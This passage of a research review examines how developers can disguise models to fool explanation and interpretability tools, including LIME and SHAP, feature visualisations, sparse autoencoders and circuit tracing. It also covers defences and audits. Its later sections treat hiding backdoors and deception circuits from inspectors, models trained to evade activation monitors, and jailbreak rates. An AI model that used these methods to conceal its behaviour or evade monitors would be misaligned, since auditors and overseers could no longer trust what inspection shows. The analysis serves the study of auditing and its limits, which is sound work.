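The models disguised to fool LIME made all the same decisions as the biased rule. SHAP was harder to fool. On the crime data, the disguised model disagreed with the biased rule in a quarter of cases, so the developer lost part of the behaviour they wanted to hide. Slack and colleagues' SHAP results don't support a claim as strong as the one in their introduction, which says that the explanations didn't flag the protected attribute as important for any test case.

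The disguise also depends on how well the model can tell real records from synthetic ones. Slack and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector catches more synthetic records with fewer false alarms. LIME still revealed the bias until the score reached about 0.8, then failed quickly. SHAP began to give misleading explanations at about 0.45 but got worse gradually, and only a very accurate detector could hide the bias from SHAP completely. Disguises made for LIME did not work against SHAP, so a developer would benefit from knowing which method the inspector planned to use.

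These models were so biased that an inspector could have caught them without LIME or SHAP, just by comparing their predictions for African-American defendants with those for other defendants. The extreme bias makes the experiment easy to interpret, because we know which field the explanation should have shown. But the experiment doesn't show how much a disguise would help a developer whose model was only slightly biased, when an inspector might depend on the explanation.

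### Looking for the switch

An inspector may be able to detect a model that uses a different rule for synthetic records, because its output for a synthetic record will sometimes differ greatly from its outputs for the closest real records. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) presents a defence based on this idea that needs only the model's outputs and a set of real records that the inspector has collected independently.

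For each record, the inspector finds the nearest real records and separates those that got the same answer from the model from those that got a different one. If $d_{\text{same}}$ and $d_{\text{other}}$ are the typical distances to the two groups, the record's score is

$$\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}.$$

If the records with the same answer are at distance 1 and the others at distance 3, the score is 0.75 and the answer looks normal. With the distances reversed, the score is 0.25 and the answer looks out of place. The inspector then measures how much lower the scores tend to be for synthetic records than for real ones and treats a large difference as a sign of a disguise.

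Carmichael and Scheirer tried this on the three datasets that Slack and colleagues had used. With SHAP's synthetic records, the difference was between −0.05 and 0.00 for undisguised models and between 0.12 and 0.25 for disguised ones, which is a comfortable margin. With LIME, undisguised models reached 0.11 and two disguised models were at 0.12. LIME's synthetic records are so unusual that even an undisguised model's answers to them can look odd. A threshold between 0.11 and 0.12 catches every disguise without a false alarm, but an inspector would have to know where to put it before seeing the results.

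The defence can also repair an explanation by throwing out suspicious synthetic records and generating new ones. On COMPAS, this brought race back among the most important features. Carmichael and Scheirer measured how highly an explanation ranked the features that the model really used. LIME scored 0.31 on the undisguised model and 0.10 on one of the disguised models, and the defence raised the second score back to 0.31.

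All of this works by finding a conflict between the model's answers to real and synthetic records, but some misleading explanations involve no such conflict. In the lender's example, the models for $k = 0$ and $k = 1$ are mirror images. If the synthetic applicants vary both attributes in the same way, both models will appear equally normal under the defence. In the August preprint *Crushing the Evidence*, Kumar and Kasyap (2026) report that a developer can evade the defence even when the inspector has the model's weights.

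### Which results have others reproduced?

Slack and colleagues' attack has the most direct support. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and got results they call "near identical" to the original. Because they mostly used the original code, they confirmed that it does what Slack and colleagues reported but did not test the idea on new data. They also did not repeat the crime and credit experiments.

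Carmichael and Scheirer ran the attack on all three datasets because they needed disguised models to test their defence. They also found it effective, but some of their numbers differ from those of Slack and colleagues. On the crime data, their models disguised against SHAP preserved 97% to 99% of the biased rule's decisions, compared with 75% in the original. If the higher figures are right, a developer can fool SHAP while keeping many more of the biased rule's decisions than the original results suggest.

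For image classifiers, Anders and colleagues provide looser support. They were a different team from Heo and colleagues and used different images, but they also changed saliency maps while keeping accuracy nearly the same. They did not repeat the experiments by Heo and colleagues. The later work on fairwashing is less independent, because all four of its authors had also worked on the 2019 paper.

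## Can a developer change what a unit inside the network appears to detect?

A developer can make a unit appear to detect something other than what it responds to in ordinary use. Three groups of researchers have done this to image classifiers trained on ImageNet, and the altered networks lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy in the main experiments. An inspector often judges a unit by the few inputs that activate it most strongly, so a developer can mislead the inspector by changing how the unit responds to those inputs.

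### What a maximum leaves out

Researchers call the search for these inputs activation maximisation, whether it covers a dataset or all possible images. ImageNet has roughly 1.28 million training photographs, so an inspector who looks at the ten that activate a unit most sees one in every 128,000. Those ten reveal very little about how the unit responds to the rest. For example, if the top ten all showed feathers and the next thousand all showed fish, the inspector would not see any of the fish.

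A feature visualisation program can't rank every possible image. It climbs from random noise $x_0$ in small steps:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \epsilon \nabla f(x_i)$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x_i)$ is the change to the pixels that raises the unit's activation fastest, and $\epsilon$ is the size of the step. The program stops at a peak it can reach from its starting point, which may not be the highest one. These steps alone tend to produce fine-grained patterns that people can't interpret, so most versions also shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at each step. The finished image can be very unlike a photograph, and Geirhos and colleagues observed that it usually activates the unit much more strongly than any photograph does.

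Suppose the feather unit from earlier scores between 0 and 1 on every photograph and 6 on the feathery texture that feature visualisation produces. The table compares it with two altered versions.

| Input or search | Original unit | Altered on a synthetic image | Altered on ten photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten strongest feather photographs | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0 |
| All other photographs | 0 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.9 |
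| Synthetic feathers | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Synthetic donut | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| *Top-activating images* | The ten feather photographs | The ten feather photographs | The next ten photographs |
| *Highest synthetic image* | Feathers | Donut | Feathers |

In the third column, the unit responds to every photograph exactly as before, but the image that activates it most, out of all images, is now a donut. No accuracy test on photographs could detect this change. In the fourth column, the unit responds to almost every photograph as before, but the ten photographs the inspector sees are different from the original ten.

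Both alterations are too simple to work well in practice. A program that starts from noise and gradually changes the image to increase the unit's activation would probably miss a single isolated image of a donut, so the developer also has to make activation rise as the image gets closer to the donut. Replacing the top ten photographs hides nothing if the next ten also show feathers, so the developer has to make sure the new top photographs show a different subject.

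### Replacing the top images across a layer

Nanfack and colleagues altered AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, so that the ten training photographs that had most strongly activated each unit, here a channel, no longer activated it strongly. Doing this to just one channel lowered the network's accuracy by 0.04 percentage points. But deleting the channel altogether lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, so a developer who wanted to hide one channel could switch it off instead of using this method.

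They therefore altered every channel in the fifth convolutional layer at once. A developer can't switch off a whole layer, since the network needs the information that passes through it. In the channels they show, other photographs, mostly from different categories, replaced nearly all of the original top five. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, to 56.2%.

The network's predictions stayed nearly the same, but the channels themselves changed more. The researchers ranked a set of images by how strongly each channel responded to them, before and after the alteration, and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$. A value of 1 means that the order is the same and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. If no images tie, the share of pairs that keep their order is

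$$\frac{1+\tau}{2}.$$

The average $\tau$ was 0.53, so about three quarters of pairs of images kept their order. In some channels, most of the order survived and mainly the top images moved, which is close to the fourth column of the table. In others, $\tau$ was close to zero. Those channels now respond to different things, so their new top images may accurately show an inspector what they detect, but not how the network used to work.

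Early layers were harder to change. The researchers measured how much the subject of the top images had changed using CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents pictures and captions in a common form. The first layer scored 0.043 and the fifth scored 0.249, where higher numbers mean a larger change. The researchers suggest two reasons for the difference. The first layer has no earlier weights that a developer could adjust to help change its responses. Early channels also detect edges, colours and textures that the rest of the network needs, so a large change could destroy information that later layers can't recover.

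A developer might also change what a channel appears to detect by shuffling the channels, so that channel 12 does what channel 40 used to do. An inspector who looked through the whole layer would still find the original pictures. Nanfack and colleagues call this the whack-a-mole problem. To check for it, they searched the altered layer for the other channel most similar to each original one, and compared that similarity with the highest similarity among the other channels of the original network. By the CLIP measure, the ratio of the first to the second averaged 0.963 in the fifth layer, so the alteration had not made the other channels more similar to the original one.

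The researchers' hardest case was channel 193, whose original top images resembled those of channel 163 after the alteration. But channel 90's top images had already resembled channel 193's just as closely in the original network. The researchers conclude that the problem is minimal, though they say their measures may be imperfect. The check also compares channels one at a time, so it could miss a feature that had spread across several. That seems a real possibility to me because the altered network still classifies photographs almost as well as before.

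### Goldfish in every channel

In a second experiment, Nanfack and colleagues tried to make photographs of goldfish the top images for every channel in the same layer. An inspector who relied on the top images would then give every channel the same label. Goldfish appeared among the top five images for eight of ten randomly chosen channels and made up the majority for six. The altered network's accuracy was 56.3%.

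The channels' rankings of photographs changed less than in the first experiment. The average $\tau$ was 0.654, so about 83% of pairs of photographs kept their order. A channel could therefore respond to most photographs much as before but respond most strongly to goldfish. A search for the channel's top photographs would correctly return those goldfish, but an inspector would be wrong to assume that the rest of the channel's responses follow the same pattern.

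Both experiments used ImageNet's training photographs, but an inspector might use others. When the researchers repeated the search on ImageNet's separate validation photographs, the first alteration replaced at least one of the original top five images in all ten channels they checked, but often left others in place. An inspector with new photographs might therefore recognise what some channels used to detect. The goldfish carried over better, appearing among the top five validation photographs in all ten channels checked.

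Neither alteration had much effect on feature visualisation. Most of one channel's top photographs showed goldfish, but its synthetic image still suggested cats. Nanfack and colleagues warn against concluding that feature visualisation is harder to fool, because they had not tried to fool it.

The researchers also altered a layer of EfficientNet, a newer network, and got similar results. The altered network had an accuracy of 77.5%.

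### Making 200 units look fairer

Nanfack and colleagues also tested the scenario described earlier, in which a developer has labels for people's gender and the regulator does not. They altered AlexNet using three quarters of a set of about 14,900 photographs with such labels, and tested the result on the rest. To find units that respond to people, they used MILAN, a program that writes a short description of what each unit detects. They chose 200 units in the second-to-last layer whose descriptions included words such as "faces" or "skin", and altered all 200 so that a bias removed from one would not reappear in another.

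The top images became more evenly split between photographs labelled as showing men and other photographs. For one unit, the ratio of the smaller group to the larger among the top 30 images almost doubled. The network's accuracy hardly changed, from 56.45% to 56.56%.

To find out whether the network's decisions were still biased, the researchers looked at the three ImageNet categories that describe people. They measured how much more often the network assigned each category to one gender group than to the other, both overall and among only the people who belonged to that category. The table gives both gaps in percentage points, before and after the alteration.

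| Category | Gap among everyone | Relative change | Gap among true members | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball player | 3.38 → 3.14 | −7% | 76.92 → 73.07 | −5% |
| Bridegroom | 2.67 → 1.90 | −29% | 12.34 → 12.34 | 0% |
| Scuba diver | 0.28 → 0.24 | −14% | 5.26 → 5.26 | 0% |

The paper's text describes these as relative differences of at most 1% for the first gap and 4% for the second. Those figures are correct as percentage points but not as relative differences, since the first gap for bridegrooms fell by more than a quarter. Two of the six gaps were under 3 points to begin with, so they could not have fallen by much. The clearest evidence that the bias survived is the 73-point gap among real baseball players.

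The 200 units did become less biased in one sense. The difference between each unit's activations for the two groups, measured across all the test photographs, shrank drastically, especially in the most biased units. So the fairer pictures may describe those units accurately, and the network may produce its biased decisions through other units or through the differences that remain. An inspector would still be wrong to infer that a network makes fairer decisions because its units look fairer.

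### Adding units that respond only to synthetic images

Geirhos and colleagues made the opposite kind of change, altering what feature visualisation displays while leaving the responses to photographs almost untouched. Their donut-and-feather unit relies on an added detector that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images used in feature visualisation. The two are easy to tell apart because feature visualisation starts from noise and produces nothing that looks like a photograph at any step.

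They extended this to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1. In one version, each unit displayed the picture belonging to the unit 100 places away. In another, the units displayed arbitrary images such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell from 69.146% to 68.744%, a loss of about four photographs in every thousand. The researchers attribute this loss to the detector, which was 99.49% accurate and occasionally misclassified photographs as synthetic images.

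The disguise also had little effect on the network's predictions for unfamiliar photographs. The altered network gave the same prediction as the original for 9,952 of 10,000 photographs in a newer collection with the same categories as ImageNet, and for 5,797 of 5,878 in a collection with none of ImageNet's categories. Turning off the small shifts and rotations in the visualisation program changed the pictures a lot, but the detector was just as accurate, so an inspector couldn't avoid the disguise that way.

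Geirhos and colleagues' second method works without a detector because feature visualisation usually drives a unit to much higher activations than photographs do. No photograph scores above 1 on the feather unit, for example, so a developer can change what happens above that level without affecting how the network handles photographs. The researchers added parts to one layer of ResNet-50, another widely used classifier. These parts stayed at zero for photographs and became active only when a unit's activation was exceptionally high. Feature visualisation then produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units in the layer.

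Neither accuracy measure changed. The altered network also gave the same prediction as the original for all 15,878 photographs in the two other collections. The method worked on earlier layers and on two layers at once, and it worked when the visualisation program started from a photograph instead of noise.

The manipulation reduced accuracy slightly more in a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist small, malicious changes to its inputs, from 63.924% to 63.784%. In that network, feature visualisation didn't always produce higher activations than photographs, so the added parts affected some photographs too.

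A developer who can make all 512 units display the same picture can also choose pictures that would look less suspicious to an inspector. The greater risk for the developer is that both methods add parts to the network, which an inspector who knows what a standard Inception-V1 or ResNet-50 contains could notice.

### Changing the picture without adding anything

Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoided this problem by adjusting only the weights of an existing network. They changed how a unit responded to images between the noise where feature visualization usually starts and a picture they chose, so that each step that increased the unit's response led towards that picture. They tried to keep the network's responses to photographs the same.

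They prove that this works in a simple case. If the slope points straight at the chosen picture and grows in proportion to the distance from it, each step removes a fixed fraction $c$ of the remaining distance $d_i$:

$$d_{i+1} = (1-c)\,d_i, \qquad 0<c<1.$$

With $c = 0.1$, less than 1% of the distance remains after 44 steps. The proof assumes a plain uphill climb without random shifts or rotations, so the researchers also tested more realistic versions.

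The main test used a ResNet-50 unit that detects wolf spiders. The researchers tried to make the unit's visualization match a photograph of a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball. The new visualizations contained the dog's eyes, the pattern of its fur and the green of the ball, but not the photograph's composition. The visualizations' similarity to the photograph, measured with CLIP on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.53 to 0.69. The network's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%.

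The unit still detected wolf spiders. Bareeva and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen photograph of a wolf spider activates the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen photograph of something else. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The unit's AUROC rounded to 1.00 both before and after the alteration.

Giving up accuracy improves the disguise only up to a point. As the researchers put more weight on changing the picture, its similarity to the Dalmatian rose to 0.72 and accuracy fell to 71.5%. With more weight than that, both similarity and accuracy fell. At the highest weights, the network classified almost nothing correctly and the pictures were no closer to the Dalmatian than the originals.

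The researchers then repeated the experiment on ten other ResNet-50 units to show that they had not picked an unusually easy one. All ten ended up with pictures that matched the word "Dalmatian" better than the name of the category the unit detected, with a similar loss of accuracy. The researchers also checked ten untargeted units in the wolf spider network. The pictures for most of these barely changed, but those for the hammerhead shark unit became noticeably less similar to the original.

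### Larger networks were easier to manipulate

To test the effect of network size, Bareeva and colleagues trained 16 versions of the VGG classifier on CIFAR-10, the small photographs used in the saliency map experiments. They tried to make the cat unit in each version display a goldfish. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Depth | Narrowest | 2 times as wide | 4 times as wide | 8 times as wide |
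|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallowest | −50.84 | −23.20 | −10.16 | −4.93 |
| Second | −45.01 | −37.62 | −5.19 | −3.05 |
| Third | −38.19 | −10.28 | −4.64 | −2.23 |
| Deepest | −30.47 | −9.78 | −4.20 | −2.29 |

The widest networks lost far less accuracy, and their pictures were generally closer to the goldfish. Deeper networks also tended to lose less accuracy, but the deepest did not always produce the closest match. A larger network probably has more room to store the false picture along with everything else it has learned.

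This result is worrying for anyone who hopes to inspect large models, but the networks were all of one type and the photographs were only 32 by 32 pixels. Larger pictures are harder to reproduce. The researchers got nearly perfect copies in networks that take very small images, but only a resemblance in ResNet-50, which takes larger ones. So a larger network may not be easier to manipulate if it also takes larger images.

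The developer may also have to choose a false picture that suits the unit. In another test, the researchers tried to make a unit that detects gondolas display various images. Photographs generally worked better than a plain colour or a sketch, and the best match was a bird on water whose outline resembled a gondola.

Results for a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, were mixed. The researchers tried to make its broccoli unit display sea lions on rocks, which lowered accuracy by about 0.9 points. The new pictures matched a description of sea lions better than one of broccoli, but direct measures of their similarity to the chosen photograph hardly changed. Heo and colleagues similarly found that, with saliency maps, hiding the true explanation was easier than producing a specific false one.

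### A weapon detector that passes assault rifles

Bareeva and colleagues' most practical example is a model that decides whether a photograph contains a weapon. They built it from CLIP's image encoder, which turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and a small classifier that makes the decision from those numbers. They labelled every assault rifle in the classifier's training data as a non-weapon. In the test, the model classified every assault rifle as a non-weapon but detected 99.3% of other weapons.

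A developer who wanted to conceal this would need to disguise the part of the model that represents assault rifles. Bareeva and colleagues looked for a direction across many units instead of a single unit. If $g(x)$ is the encoder's internal activity for photograph $x$, the direction is the difference between two averages:

$$v = \bar{g}_{\text{rifles}} - \bar{g}_{\text{other photographs}}$$

They used 27 photographs of assault rifles for the first average and 500 random ImageNet photographs for the second. The feature's activation for a new photograph is $f(x) = v \cdot g(x)$, which is high when the encoder's activity resembles its activity for rifles. Feature visualisation clearly displayed a rifle for this feature until they altered the encoder to make the visualisation display a gentoo penguin.

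| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assault rifles classified as non-weapons | 100% | 100% |
| Other weapons classified as weapons | 99.30% | 98.04% |
| How well the feature detects assault rifles (AUROC) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| How well the feature detects gentoo penguins (AUROC) | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Similarity of the visualisation to the penguin photograph | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The feature detects rifles as well as before but looks like a penguin detector. It also became slightly better at detecting penguins, so its behaviour on photographs changed slightly. The model now misses about 20 in every 1,000 other weapons, up from 7. An inspector who never saw the original might not find this higher miss rate suspicious.

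Bareeva and colleagues describe how an audit could go wrong. The auditor uses a method such as a sparse autoencoder to divide the model's internal activity into features, looks at a feature visualisation for each one, and then uses an attribution method to find which features contributed to a decision. In the original model, the auditor would see a rifle feature pushing the answer towards "non-weapon", which would expose the false labels. In the altered model, they would see a penguin feature doing this instead, as it should in a weapon detector.

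The auditor can reach the wrong conclusion even if every step of this audit works as intended. The attribution method correctly identifies the feature that mattered, but the auditor has mislabeled it.

The researchers did not carry out this audit. They chose the direction themselves, using photographs of rifles, and a sparse autoencoder might find a different direction or split the rifle feature into several parts. The manipulation would also deceive only an auditor who relies on feature visualisation alone, since the photographs that activate the feature most strongly still show rifles.

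Bareeva and colleagues say that the alteration makes the flaw "effectively impossible" to discover in their scenario, but an auditor could find it by testing the model on assault rifles, because the model gets every one wrong. Anyone auditing a weapon detector would presumably run that test. The alteration would be more useful for hiding a flaw that an auditor had no reason to test for, such as a failure on one obscure type of object.

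### How far these results reach

The three studies are good evidence that a unit's maximum can be a poor guide to the rest of its behaviour, because different researchers reached this result in different ways. But each disguise targeted a known inspection method. Nanfack and colleagues changed the top photographs and left the synthetic images largely intact, and Bareeva and colleagues did the reverse. Neither study produced a unit whose top photographs and synthetic images both suggest the same false answer. Geirhos and colleagues think a developer could easily adapt their second method to change the top photographs too, but they did not demonstrate this.

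Disguises that make feature visualisation show a specific false picture without adding parts to the network also covered few features at a time. When Bareeva and colleagues disguised one unit in ResNet-50, the network's accuracy fell by about one point. They did not test how much accuracy would fall if a developer disguised hundreds of units. Geirhos and colleagues could disguise whole layers, but only by adding parts that an inspector might find.

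None of the three studies had inspectors examine the altered networks. The researchers judged success by eye or by calculating similarity scores, so they did not measure how often a person would accept a false picture. Some of the ResNet-50 pictures combine a Dalmatian's fur with patches of tennis-ball green, and an experienced inspector might find them odd.

All the networks in these experiments take images as input. Feature visualisation depends on changing a pixel by a tiny amount and seeing whether the unit's activation rises. A program can't change a word by a tiny amount, so people who inspect language models rely more on other methods.

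## Do these results carry over to language models?

Nobody seems to have shown directly that these results carry over to language models. Searches of the research literature up to October 2026 found no study in which someone misled an inspector's independently trained sparse autoencoder by altering the language model. The evidence is indirect. The methods people use on language models can go wrong at several steps even when the developer is honest, and in one study of image classifiers, researchers altered circuits as well as single units.

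A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It updates these lists layer by layer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. An inspector can record the numbers at any layer and use a sparse autoencoder to separate them into features.

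### Training a dictionary

The inspector runs a large body of text through the model and saves its activity $h$ at one layer. They then train the autoencoder on this activity. Its encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list $z$, with one number for each dictionary entry, and its decoder $D$ tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimises the average over all the text of

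$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalises the sum of the activations in $z$, with weight $\lambda$, so that only a few entries are active for any token. The dictionaries can be large. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a study of language models with planted behaviours, uses one with 16,384 entries for a single layer of a small model.

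The price has a side effect. Suppose a feature is present with strength $s$, and one entry matches it exactly without overlapping any others. Training then favours the activation that minimises $(s-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is

$$z = s - \lambda/2,$$

or zero if $s$ is less than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, features of strength 5, 0.5 and 0.1 get activations of 4.8, 0.3 and 0. The dictionary understates the first two and leaves out the third. Some newer designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest activations, commonly between 32 and 150, but they drop everything below the cut.

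A weak feature can strongly affect a model's output, because later layers can give it large weights. Suppose the model's activity has two parts. One is always $+10$ or $-10$, and the other is 1 for one token in a hundred and 0 otherwise. If the output depends only on the second part, a dictionary that reconstructs only the first misses everything that determines the output, even though it misses only about 0.01% of the activity, measured by squared size. Inspectors can test for this by feeding the reconstructed activity back into the model and checking whether its outputs change, but the test covers only the text they try.

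The choice of text matters for a similar reason. Training minimises an average, so a feature of strength 5 that appears once in a million tokens adds only 0.000025 to the average error if the dictionary ignores it. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in the text, ignoring the backdoor adds no error, so training does not push the dictionary to include an entry for it. This follows from the formula rather than from an experiment, but it gives a developer who knows the trigger an advantage over an inspector who doesn't.

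Chance also affects which features an inspector finds. According to Barez and colleagues, dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. A developer would find it hard to tailor a disguise to a particular feature, because they can't predict exactly which features the inspector will find. But the inspector can't conclude much from a missing feature, since it may be missing by chance.

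### Labelling the entries

A new dictionary entry is an unlabeled direction in the model's activity. People or programs label it based on the text that activates it most strongly. This has the same weakness as judging a unit in an image model by the photographs that activate it most.

Labels can fail without any tampering. Barez and colleagues give the example of an entry that seems to mean "starts with S" but stays inactive on the word "short", because a more specific entry for "short" activates instead. The label could fit every example the inspector sees even though the entry misses some words beginning with S. An inspector can look for these gaps by comparing the entry with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one chosen concept from the model's activity. They can also suppress the entry and see whether the concept disappears from the model's answers.

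The set of active entries can also change a lot when the text changes very little. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed or added one token in short texts and compared the $k$ most active entries before and after:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|I_k(z) \cap I_k(z')|}{k}$$

Here $I_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ most active entries for the original text, and $I_k(z')$ is the set for the changed text. In the main example, a dictionary for the model Gemma2-9B, a token chosen to cause as much change as possible cut the overlap to between 20% and 30%. A token chosen to imitate the entries for an unrelated text nearly doubled the overlap with that text. Attacks on individual entries could switch off about 90% of those targeted.

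Ordinary changes of wording had a smaller but not negligible effect. When Li and colleagues asked a language model to replace one word with a synonym, on average only 66% to 73% of the most active entries stayed the same, depending on the model and dictionary. But none of the individual entries they were tracking switched on or off, so an inspector may get steadier results by following one well-chosen entry than by reading the whole list.

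Li and colleagues argue that the dictionaries are mostly at fault, because the model's own activity still contained the original concept. The hostile changes raised the rate at which probes missed the concept by at most 4.5 percentage points. This evidence is limited because each probe tests for one broad property, such as whether a headline is about business, and a new word could change much else that the model represents without changing the probe's result.

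These experiments tamper with the inputs and leave the model unchanged, so they don't show whether a developer could make a dictionary's output misleading by changing the model. An inspector can avoid doctored examples by choosing the text, and the results give a reason not to let the developer supply it, since even honest-looking wordings can produce noticeably different lists of features.

### Connecting features into a circuit

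A list of active features doesn't explain how the model gets from one to the next. Some researchers look for circuits among the parts of the original model. But those parts are often large and hard to describe, so others build a stand-in network out of features.

One such method, Circuit Tracer, replaces the model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what an MLP will output from what goes in, using a small number of active features. For each prompt, the program then draws a graph with links from earlier features to the later ones they influence. In the simplest case, the strength of a link is

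$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\,(r_t \cdot w_s),$$

where $z_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature, $w_s$ is the direction it writes to and $r_t$ is the direction the later feature reads from. If the activation is 3 and the product of the two directions is 0.5, the earlier feature adds 1.5 to the later one. The full calculation adds up such contributions across several layers. The graph is usually too big to read, so researchers remove weak links and group features together.

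A wrong label can now make the explanation of a whole decision wrong. Barez and colleagues describe a possible monitor that stops a model if its "explosives" features activate features for a chemical ingredient. If the ingredient's feature had a harmless label, the monitor could detect the correct link but fail to flag it. The weapon detector described earlier, whose rifle feature looks like a penguin, would cause the same kind of mistake.

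Circuit Tracer also treats the model's attention patterns as fixed. The graph can show what information moved between tokens for a given prompt, but not why attention moved that information. A mechanism that worked mainly by redirecting attention might therefore be hard to see.

### The stand-in and the original

The features in such a circuit belong to the transcoders, which only approximate the MLPs they replace. Two networks can produce the same output in different ways, so either the replacement model or the original may contain a mechanism that the other lacks. Barez and colleagues point out that if an inspector finds no "deception circuit" in the replacement model, the original may still contain one.

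The gap can be large enough to affect behaviour. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted existing sparse autoencoders into six language models, so that the later layers received the rebuilt activity instead of the original. They tried two kinds of jailbreak, in which an attacker adds text to a harmful request to get the model to comply. The median success rate fell from 55% to 19% for one kind and from 19% to 10% for the other.

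Saiyed and colleagues present this as a possible defence, but it also means that inspectors who tested the combined system would underestimate how easily someone could jailbreak the original model. Inspectors can avoid this by reading the features without feeding the rebuilt activity back into the model, but many tests of features' effects require feeding it back.

Inspectors can also check a proposed circuit against the original model. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it weakens the behaviour, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour when inspectors replace all activity outside it with activity from a different input. Barez and colleagues say that small circuits rarely meet both standards, and that circuits typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in behaviour. The rest may come from backup routes or from parts that handle unusual cases, and those parts might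 contain a rare hidden behaviour.

### What a clean result covers

A search for dangerous mechanisms can rule them out only in the part of the model it examined. Barez and colleagues imagine an inspector who reports finding no deception circuit after analysing 30% of a model's computations. The circuit could be in the other 70%. If the developer is honest, the inspector may have no reason to think the unexamined part is worse than the examined part. But a developer who wants to hide a deception circuit, and knows where the inspector will look, has a reason to keep it somewhere else.

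The same problem affects lists of features. In another example from the survey, a safety team studies the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception and concludes that the model has become safer. But features with harmless labels can also contribute to deception, and the team never tested those. If one layer's dictionary had 16,384 entries, 1,000 features would be about 6% of them.

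Barez and colleagues recommend that inspectors state how much they examined. For instance, an inspector could report finding no deception circuit among the parts and links with the top 10% of scores. This claim is much weaker than saying that the model has no such circuit, but the inspector can support it.

Examining everything might not settle the matter either. The survey describes three teams' work on how small, simple networks that nobody had tried to disguise carry out certain mathematical operations. The first team proposed an explanation, the second called it incomplete and proposed another, and the third found both incomplete.

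### Changing a circuit on purpose

Among these studies, the only direct attempts to manipulate circuits used image classifiers. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) changed the top photographs and synthetic images together, for every channel in a layer. Earlier experiments on AlexNet had changed the top photographs but left the synthetic images mostly intact.

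The table shows the change in accuracy and the share of image pairs that kept their order when ranked by a channel's response. The last column gives this share, converted from the paper's average Kendall's $\tau$ as before.

| Altered layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fifth layer | 56.5% | 56.0% | 87% |
| AlexNet, fourth layer | 56.5% | 55.7% | 36% |
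| ResNet-50, an early layer | 80.3% | 79.6% | 31% |

The pictures are most clearly misleading in AlexNet's fifth layer, because the channels there still ranked most images as before. In the other two layers, most pairs of images switched order in the rankings. Those channels now respond to different things, so their new pictures may be fairly accurate.

An attentive inspector would probably notice something wrong anyway, because most channels in an altered layer ended up with the same top photographs and almost the same synthetic image. This makes the pictures uninformative but not convincing. Even so, agreement between the two kinds of picture does not guarantee that either is a good guide to the channel.

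The researchers then looked at the circuit behind a chosen channel. Their program scored the filters in earlier layers by how much the channel's output depended on them, and kept the highest-scoring ones. In the examples shown, at least half of the channels at each earlier layer of the circuit remained after the manipulation, mostly with similar pictures. When the program kept only 30% of the parameters, the chosen channel's original picture also came back. An inspector could therefore detect the manipulation by removing low-scoring filters, without needing the original network.

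A separate manipulation aimed at the circuits was more successful. Nanfack and colleagues applied it to ten channels in each of three AlexNet layers, one channel at a time. The chosen channel mostly kept its picture and its responses to photographs, and the network's accuracy hardly changed. But the channel's circuit now ran through largely different channels in the earlier layers. The researchers judged both the old and new circuits plausible.

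The new circuits may be accurate. When the program kept more than about half of the parameters, the circuits from the altered networks reproduced the channels' original responses about as well as the original circuits did. The alteration may have moved the computation to other channels. If so, the new circuit correctly describes the altered network, and the developer can choose which true explanation the inspector gets, as in the lender's example.

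Changing many circuits at once was harder. When the researchers targeted 30 channels together, accuracy was 55.8%, but the importance rankings of the earlier filters still correlated at around 0.6 with the original rankings. One of the two circuits they show from this test barely changed.

I expect the basic problem to carry over to language models, because they too can produce the same output in more than one way. The particular manipulations may not carry over, because they targeted one way of scoring filters in image classifiers, while circuit methods for language models use different scores and often a stand-in network.

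### Who trains the dictionary?

If an inspector trains a sparse autoencoder on the altered model, a developer who wants to hide a feature from it has to do so without controlling the autoencoder's training text or random initialization. The image experiments did not include this obstacle.

There is some evidence that language models can resist other kinds of inspection. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of models with hidden behaviours, trained not to reveal them under questioning. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) reports that researchers can also train language models to evade monitors of their internal activity. Neither result settles what would happen with a new dictionary, which doesn't start from a list of questions or concepts to detect.

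However, inspectors might not train a new dictionary. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the auditors didn't use sparse autoencoders because training them for each model would have taken too much time and effort. *The Model Organism Lottery* used dictionaries trained on the original model to examine versions with planted behaviours. Reusing a dictionary saves a lot of work, but the old dictionary may have no entry for a feature that appeared during the later training. The feature might show up as a mixture of old entries or be left in the reconstruction error.

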